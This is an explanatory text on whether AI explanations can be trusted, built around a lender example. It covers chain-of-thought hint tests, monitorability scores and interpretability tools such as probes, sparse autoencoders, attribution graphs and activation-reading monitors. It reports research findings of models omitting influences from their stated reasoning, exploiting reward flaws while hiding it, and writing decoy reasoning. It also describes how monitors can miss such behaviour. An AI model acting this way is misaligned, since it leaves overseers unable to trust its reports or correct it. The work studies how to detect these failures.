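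An organization can still test its explanation method by planting a shortcut. The lender could add a meaningless column to a copy of its training data, such as whether the application number is odd, and alter the outcomes so that odd numbers default more often. It would train a second network on the copy, confirm that switching between odd and even numbers changes the score, and check whether the letters explaining that network's refusals mention application numbers. If they don't, the lender has good reason to distrust the letters it sends about the real network's decisions. If they do, the method can find one strong shortcut in a network of this kind, but the test doesn't show whether the real network has shortcuts.

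## What experiments show about the reasons language models give

Language models can write their own explanations, which are easier for a deployer to get than any other kind. Suppose the lender starts using a language model to read borderline applications and recommend approval or refusal. A loan officer can ask the model for its reasons and get a reply in plain English within seconds, without attribution software or access to the model's weights. With a reasoning model, the officer may not have to ask, because developers train such models to write a chain of thought, a passage of working, before they answer.

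The reply may still be a justification rather than a rationale. A model has learned from human writing what a good reason for refusing a loan looks like, and it can produce one regardless of what led to its recommendation. People do this too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were shown not to be the causes. A chain of thought is somewhat more likely to be a rationale than a reply to a later question, because the model writes it first and reads it while producing the answer, so the text can affect the answer. But it may leave out other things that affected the answer.

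### The hint test

To check, researchers plant a reason, much as others pasted a hospital tag onto X-rays. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
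4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions without the hint and then again with it. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 120 questions, switches to some other option on 15 and keeps its answer on 365. The researchers analyze only the 120. If the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning on 48 of them, the faithfulness rate is 48/120, or 40 percent. On the other 72, the model gives other reasons for an answer it did not choose without the hint.

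Some of those 72 switches may be luck, since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives an example with four options. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks the hinted option 25 percent of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85 percent of runs. The hint caused 0.80/0.85, or 94 percent, of those picks. But researchers observe only the 25 and 85 percent rates, which let them conclude that the hint caused at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71 percent, of the picks, but not which ones.

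This kind of noise has already misled researchers. One of OpenAI's tests seemed to show a model's reasoning becoming less revealing late in training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the drop to chance. The model had largely stopped giving deliberately wrong answers, and the test was counting unintentional mistakes.

### How often models mention the hint

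Turpin and co-authors introduced this kind of test in 2023, using models that wrote out their reasoning only when prompted. According to Young, they either arranged worked examples so that the positions of the answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

Chen and co-authors at Anthropic then tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones. Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights and scored the same cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning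 depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for key phrases and passed the unclear cases to three other models.

| Model | Chen and co-authors | Young, Claude as judge | Young, key phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 85% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 90% | 98% |
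| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 40% | 37% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate nearly doubled between the two studies. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a looser judge and perhaps an updated model. The gap between the last two columns is harder to justify, because the model's text is identical in both. A supplier could therefore describe Qwen3.5-27B as 68 or 99 percent faithful without changing the model, so a faithfulness rate means little unless the supplier also names the hints and the judge.

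How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. With Claude as judge, they acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79 percent of cases, a professor's opinion in 54 percent and a claim that they had chosen the same answer before in 36 percent. If that pattern is right, the lender should worry about a colleague's note in the file reading "looks like a refusal to me", because a model is likely to leave out that sort of influence. But the other scoring method put the professor's opinion at 97 percent, the highest of all. Much of the difference probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds.

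A deployer may never see the text that contains the acknowledgement. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 percent and zero. The paper says the models "suppress" acknowledgements, which may be too strong, since nobody had asked them to discuss hints in their answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the original. A loan officer who reads only the recommendation, or a summary, has weaker evidence than the researchers had.

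### Reasoning that a task needs

The hint test may be an unfair test of chains of thought, because copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish a model's *propensity* to think out loud from the *necessity* of doing so. Language models process each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A result computed near the top can return to the bottom layers only as text that the model writes and then reads back. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory.

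A model that leaves a necessary step out of its written reasoning fails the task, but it can omit a professor's opinion without doing worse. Consistent with this, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that monitors tested on the MonitorBench benchmark did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. Even when a task requires written reasoning, Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could write down the harmless part and leave out the incriminating part.

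They also argue that a chain of thought can be useful without being complete. Models caught exploiting flaws in their training tasks or obeying malicious instructions on a website have often written in their reasoning that they were doing so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". A monitor, usually a second language model that reads the reasoning, can flag such text. This requires *monitorability*, meaning that a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour from what it sees. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. Its reasoning is not fully faithful, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it.

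OpenAI scores monitorability by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. In one test, the model gets a programming task that cannot be done honestly. If its code passes the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect it.

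OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that most leading models were fairly monitorable. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally helped. The exception was a task about siding with the user in personal disputes, where monitorability was very low and the influence was again one the model does not need to write down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) also found that people could follow the reasoning of several leading models, and that the reasoning contained most of what people needed to reach the same answer.

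OpenAI also tried the loan officer's method of asking afterwards, with questions such as whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped, but mostly because of the new chain of thought that the model wrote before replying. An officer who asks "why?" and sees only the reply therefore misses the more informative part of the output.

Evidence that a model's stated reasoning is useful for monitoring doesn't establish that the reasoning is faithful, or vice versa. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied three models on two tasks. In the first task, which concerned security flaws in code, they found the relevant information inside the models and showed that it influenced the output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common label. In the second, a monitor could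 tell which answers a hint from an authority had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism.

### What training does to the evidence

A chain of thought is worth reading partly because training usually rewards reasoning models for a correct final answer, regardless of how the reasoning looks. A model therefore gets no extra reward for making its reasoning look innocent.

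If a developer starts penalizing reasoning that mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Both earn the same reward, so the absence of suspicious text in the chain of thought becomes much weaker evidence that the model behaved well. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained models under this kind of pressure, and their tests detected that the models had become harder to monitor.

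The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. Penalties for length encourage a model to skip steps. Showing the reasoning to customers for transparency also gives the developer a commercial motive to tidy it up. Some supervision of the reasoning may still be justified, since it might teach models to reason more safely, and Korbak and colleagues don't settle whether that benefit outweighs the risks.

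Developers can apply such pressure by mistake. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, and concluded that this had probably done little harm. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern added by the accidental grading. The lender can't run that investigation on a model it buys, but it can ask the supplier whether the reasoning text was ever graded during training.

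### The models of late 2026

The evidence was still reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a model that controls its chain of thought far better than its predecessor. The card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

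| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on maths problems with no written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which was about a historical official. It filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly with no visible use of that text.

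The last row of the table matters most for the argument from necessity. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to solve the problems that the model solves half the time. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, but even a much smaller rise in the time horizon would mean that many tasks no longer require written working. For those tasks, monitoring would depend only on the model's propensity to write down its reasons.

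Monitorability fell even when nobody encouraged Astra to evade the monitor. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, and the gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length. The gap remained in a test with medical cases, where the researchers added the patient's own opinion of the diagnosis to the file. This shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In the terms of TS 6254, this is a justification, and a monitor reading it had trouble detecting the patient's influence. Oddly, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's answers did, so the decline isn't uniform.

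OpenAI is fairly confident that direct grading of the reasoning did not cause the change. It has also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so some of the reasoning for hard tasks should still be visible in the chain of thought. But a model's monitorability score can't be assumed to hold for its successor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, including whether complex reasoning still requires a chain of thought.

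### Can a model observe its own states?

Asking a model for its reasons would be more worthwhile if models had some access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets strict criteria for such access. A model's report about its own state must be accurate and must depend on that state. The model must also register the state internally before reporting it, and can't just infer it from its own earlier output. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer doesn't meet these criteria if it only learned to write that in training.

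The main experimental method is *concept injection*. Researchers add a pattern of activity linked to some concept to a model's internal state, without changing the visible text, and ask the model whether it notices anything. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used such a task and found internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where it says the intervention occurred. At least some reports therefore depend on the internal state.

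Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this amounts to introspection. They found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the input, which suggests that the models detected only that something was odd. In another experiment, models had predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a more negative result. Researchers injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it where the answer formed. They could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of it than the control conditions did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

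I think the evidence is mixed. Even the positive results fall short of what a loan officer wants, because noticing one strong, artificial disturbance is much easier than working out which of 50 facts in a file tipped a recommendation. Models can also misdescribe how they do simple sums.

### What the hint test misses

An explanation can leave something out without containing anything false, but the hint test counts every omission as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reran the test on three small models and, as is usual with this test, found that at least 80 percent of cases were unfaithful. They then ran other tests on those cases, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, so the text had influenced those answers.

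They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(with hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

where the new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability starts at 0.10, rises to 0.40 when the researchers add only the hint, and rises to 0.35 when they swap in only the new reasoning. The direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect 0.25. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

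This is a good argument that such reasoning affects the answer, but it offers less comfort to someone reading the reasoning. If a colleague's note leads the lender's model to build a case about debts, and that case leads to a refusal, the debts did affect the decision. The explanation might even qualify as a rationale under TS 6254, which requires only one or more of the causes. But without the note the model might have argued for approval, and neither the officer nor the applicant would know that.

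Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that models often omit hints for lack of space. When they sampled 16 chains of thought per question, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90 percent of cases. Repeated sampling did little to increase the small models' mentions of hints hidden in the question's formatting. The lender sends only one letter, so a reason that appears in only some samples could still be missing from it. The study's judge also missed about two-thirds of the real mentions, although a stricter keyword check did not change the comparison with the other tests.

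The hint test can also miss unfaithful reasoning. It detects only influences that a researcher has planted, and a chain of thought that mentions the hint passes even if every other reason in it is invented. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions, without hints. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether applicant A is a worse risk than B, and yes again when asked whether B is a worse risk than A, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, whatever caused the answers. Models trained to reason did better on this test but still sometimes failed it.

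The lender can run a version of the hint test on its own files. It could take 200 applications that contain a colleague's note, run each one 30 times with the note and 30 times without, and compare the refusal rates. The difference estimates the note's effect without relying on the model's own explanation. The lender could then read the reasoning from the same runs to see how often it cites the note as a factor. It would have to repeat the test for every other influence it suspects, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

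## What experiments inside language models show

When the lender runs a hint test, it changes the file and checks whether the model's answer changes. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its *activations*, the numbers its units output as it processes the file, and change them partway through. Recording activations is easy, even in a model with billions of weights, but working out what they represent is hard.

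### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each unit, or neuron, in the lender's two-unit network has one job, but neurons in large models often seem to have several unrelated jobs. A well-known neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

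Suppose a small model has two neurons and uses them for three concepts:

| Concept | Output of neuron 1 per unit of strength | Output of neuron 2 per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts | 1 | 0 |
| Unstable job | 0 | 1 |
| Suspected fraud | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A file that suggests fraud at strength 5 produces activations of (3, 4) in two neurons, and a file that shows heavy debts at strength 3 produces (3, 0). Neuron 1 has an activation of 3 in both cases, so someone who watches only that neuron can't tell a debtor from a suspected fraudster. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the two neurons' activations.

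Some researchers now dispute this picture. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in one early image network mostly to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. He finds that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, at least 99 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire. If this holds up, researchers could study a network directly instead of first training a second network to interpret it. But both papers come from one company, Goodfire, Cammarata calls his a working hypothesis, and most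 of the tools in use assume the older view.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* tests whether activations contain one particular piece of information. Suppose the lender's application form doesn't ask for gender, and the lender wants to know whether its language model infers gender anyway from names and job titles. Engineers take 2,000 past files for which they know the answer, run each through the model and record the activations h at one layer. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

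p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. With w = (2, −1), b = −2 and activations of (3, 1), the sum in the exponent is 3 and p is 0.95. If the probe also does well on files that the engineers held back, the activations contain the applicant's gender in some form.

That doesn't establish that the model uses it. The activations might only record the applicant's first name, in which case the probe itself has learned which names are women's. To find out whether the information matters, engineers intervene. They remove the part of the activations that lies along w,

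h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

and let the later layers carry on from h′. In the example, w·h is 5 and ‖w‖² is 5, so h′ = (3, 1) − (2, −1) = (1, 2). The probe now gives the same p for every applicant. If the model's refusal rates for women change, and change more than they do when engineers remove a random direction of the same size, then something along that direction was affecting the decisions. No change would be less conclusive, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

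This is much closer to a rationale than anything the model writes about itself. But as with TCAV, the concept-testing method for images, someone has to suspect that gender plays a role before they can probe for it.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a *sparse autoencoder*, researchers try to get a list of concepts without naming any in advance. They train a second, much simpler network to rewrite the activations x as a longer list of internal features h, most of them zero, and then to rebuild x from that list. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

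h = max(0, W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

W_E and W_D are tables of weights, b_E and b_D are constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes long descriptions by adding up the strengths of all the features, and λ sets the size of this penalty. Researchers fix the length of each feature's direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making h tiny and W_D huge.

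In the two-neuron model, an autoencoder with three features could describe the activations (3, 4) in two ways.

| Description | Rebuilt activations | ‖h‖₁ | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts 3, unstable job 4 | (3, 4) | 7 | 0.7 |
| Suspected fraud 5 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.5 |

Both are perfect reconstructions, and training favours the second because it is shorter. The second is right if fraud is rare and usually appears alone, but wrong for an applicant who merely has debts and an unstable job. The method assumes that shorter descriptions tend to be the true ones.

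The features come without names, so people or another language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a label. To score the label, a judge model uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. If the judge is right about 85 texts out of 100, the score is 0.85. Early results on this kind of measure looked promising. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that learned features consistently scored higher than its baselines, especially in a model's early layers.

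In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent of the scrambling test for saliency maps by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, across a wide range of model sizes, the features scored about as well as features from trained models on both labels and reconstruction. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so a feature that fires on the word "mortgage" is probably easy to find in either kind of model. Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend routine comparison with a random network, along with measures of how abstract the features are. Without such a comparison, a high label score from a supplier is very little evidence of what its model has learned.

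Downstream tasks, which people want done for their own sake, are a better test, and results on them have also been disappointing. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on such tasks. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

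Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the *reward model*, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One flaw was that the reward model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an AI auditor various tools and asked it to find the single cause of the odd behaviour. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setup. They found features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the goal that connected them. In an earlier experiment, auditors had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same documents that had given the model its goal. An outside auditor would rarely have those documents, or know which ones mattered.

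Sparse autoencoders and probes are still a useful check on tools that produce more fluent explanations, because they apply simple operations to the activations and so can add little that isn't already there.

### Attribution graphs

Features on their own don't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a way to trace the steps, using a simplified copy of the model. A language model has attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons and leave the attention layers alone:

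1. They train a large set of features to reproduce the output of the neurons. As with a sparse autoencoder, the loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty for using many features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one.
2. They run the original model on one prompt, hold its attention patterns fixed, and add an error term wherever the copy's numbers differ from the original's. On that prompt, the copy now gives exactly the original's output.
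3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, which is its activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two.
4. They drop the weak connections, then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

The result is an *attribution graph*. Suppose two features connect to a third that promotes the answer "Austin". A feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. A feature for naming capitals has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 3. The "Austin" feature therefore receives 5. The contributions add up exactly because the researchers hold everything else fixed.

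*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested their graphs by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and observing its output.

| Task | Path in the graph | Change to the features | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
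| Name the capital of the state containing Dallas | Dallas, then Texas, then Austin | California put in place of Texas | Sacramento |
| Rhyme with "grab it" | "Rabbit" is active before the line begins | "Rabbit" suppressed | A line ending in "habit" |
| Choose a symptom to ask a pregnant patient about | Symptoms, then preeclampsia (a dangerous complication), then visual disturbances | Preeclampsia suppressed | Decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis |
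| Add 36 and 59 | Last digit and rough size, in parallel | "Ends in 6" suppressed | 98 instead of 95 |

The Dallas result is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, since it is hard to see why swapping in California would otherwise produce Sacramento. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this on almost every prompt they examined.

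The addition example matters most for anyone who asks a model for its reasons. The model used two paths. One used something like a memorized table to get from a 6 and a 9 to a last digit of 5, and the other estimated that the total was near 92. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in that longer conversation and found the same two paths, with no carrying.

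In the terms of TS 6254, the model's reply was a justification, because the school method is sufficient to reach 95 but the model didn't use it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever weight adjustments reduced its errors. Nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method. The same argument applies to a language model that recommends refusing a loan and then explains why, though nobody has traced a case like that in comparable detail.

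### What the simplified copy leaves out

These published cases are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues describe them as a biased sample. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the published cases, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Much of what is missing involves attention. The copy reuses the original's attention patterns, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with three options, and it correctly chose B. The graph traced this choice to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Explanations of many decisions about a loan file could have the same gap, because the model has to select the relevant facts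 from a long document.

The error terms leave more unexplained, because they affect later features but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. In one test, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The copy is likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs, which are often the ones an investigator cares about.

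The copy can also produce the right output through different steps from the original's. Without the corrections in step 2, the best copy of a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on a set of prompts that left out the easiest predictions. With the corrections, the outputs match by construction, so the match is not evidence that the intermediate steps are the same. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the copy and the original in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. This is why Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to interventions that change what the original model writes.

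Lindsey and colleagues defend the method by comparing it to a microscope. A single clear case can show that a mechanism exists, and some of the mechanisms they found surprised them, so a researcher with a probe might never have thought to look for them. That is fair, and one well-traced sum is enough to refute the idea that a model's account of its own method can be taken on trust, but it doesn't show how often such accounts are wrong. They also write that finding no problem in a model would be only modest evidence of safety, since there is a significant chance that their tools would have missed one. Likewise, if the graph of a refusal contains no feature for gender, the lender has only modest evidence that gender played no part.

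### Several explanations for one network

A more basic objection is that even a perfect match between an explanation and a network may not show which explanation is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

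With so few units, the researchers could test every candidate. They first looked for parts of the network that do the whole job alone and found many, each with several consistent readings of what its units compute. They then started from two different algorithms and searched the network for groups of units that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps, so that changing a step in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always gives the same output. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places.

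So explanations that contradict each other can all pass the strictest tests in the field, including tests by intervention. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation needs only to predict what the network does and allow people to control it. A lender that wants to stop gender from affecting refusals could accept that view, because if an intervention keeps working on new files, it matters little whether a rival explanation would have worked too. An applicant who has asked for *the* reason is in a worse position, because the lender could choose whichever of several well-tested explanations sounded best.

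Explanations may be unusually easy to fit to a toy network with four possible inputs, and the variety of tasks a large model performs might rule out most of the alternatives. But a large model also has far more parts in which to find a match, and nobody can run the exhaustive search that would settle the question. Méloux and colleagues also mention requiring each explanation to pass several different kinds of test, which seems sensible either way.

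### Translating activations into text

The newest tools produce sentences in place of features or graphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced *natural language autoencoders* in May 2026. They make two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a set of activations h and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations as ĥ. The researchers train both to minimize the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and report

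fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (variance of h)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 is perfect. The researchers first trained the two copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't reward statements for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

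Better evidence comes from editing the text. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the instructions given to the model included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The verbalizer's text did mention it. The researchers changed the text so that even numbers earned a penalty, used the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change in the activations, and applied it to the model. Odd answers became more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. (The behaviour itself was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

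The tool has also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's text referred to Russian long before the model switched, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. Looking for the cause, the researchers found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another test, they rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

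Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors using the new tool on the model with the hidden motive found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, without access to the training data. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model. Anthropic also used the tool to look for signs that a model recognized it was being tested, and found them on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations.

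However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate about the text the model had read, and that training didn't reduce the rate. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may also infer things that the activations don't contain. Its explanations may then be plausible without being accurate, which is the problem it was built to avoid. If it wrote that the lender's model regarded an applicant as unreliable, it could be reading the activations or making a good guess about how a model would judge such a file.

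*Activation oracles*, a related tool, answer questions about activations, such as what language a text is in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores of the oracles they trained by 10 percent, and that an oracle can use the question itself to make up an answer. The *Jacobian lens* is much simpler and reads out concepts from each layer with a single linear formula. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

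### Monitors that read activations

A deployer could use any of these tools to monitor a model while it works, as well as to investigate it afterwards. The case for monitoring this way has become stronger as written reasoning has become less informative, because a monitor that reads activations doesn't rely on what the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and also cites the drop in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

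Lindsey's update, from December 2026, also describes a change in Anthropic's aims. For years, his team mainly tried to understand networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

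False alarms are one reason for caution with any monitor of this kind. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary conversations, it will flag about 100 out of every 10,000, and if only one in 10,000 involves real misconduct, nearly all the alarms will be false. The monitor is still useful as a filter, because people can review 100 conversations more easily than 10,000. Misses are harder to measure than false alarms, because nobody knows how much misconduct went unflagged. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that are "poorly understood".

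### Who can look inside

All of these methods require access to a model's activations, which in practice usually means having its weights. Their other requirements differ greatly.

| Method | Needed besides the weights | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labeled examples of one property | Very low, so it could run on every token |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network, and labels for its features | Low |
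| Attribution graph | A simplified copy with up to millions of features | An hour or two of a trained researcher's time per prompt, plus testing |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two more copies of the model, trained together | Hundreds of tokens of text for each set of activations |

The last method is impractical for reading every token of a document longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training it is also expensive, although a large company could afford it. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

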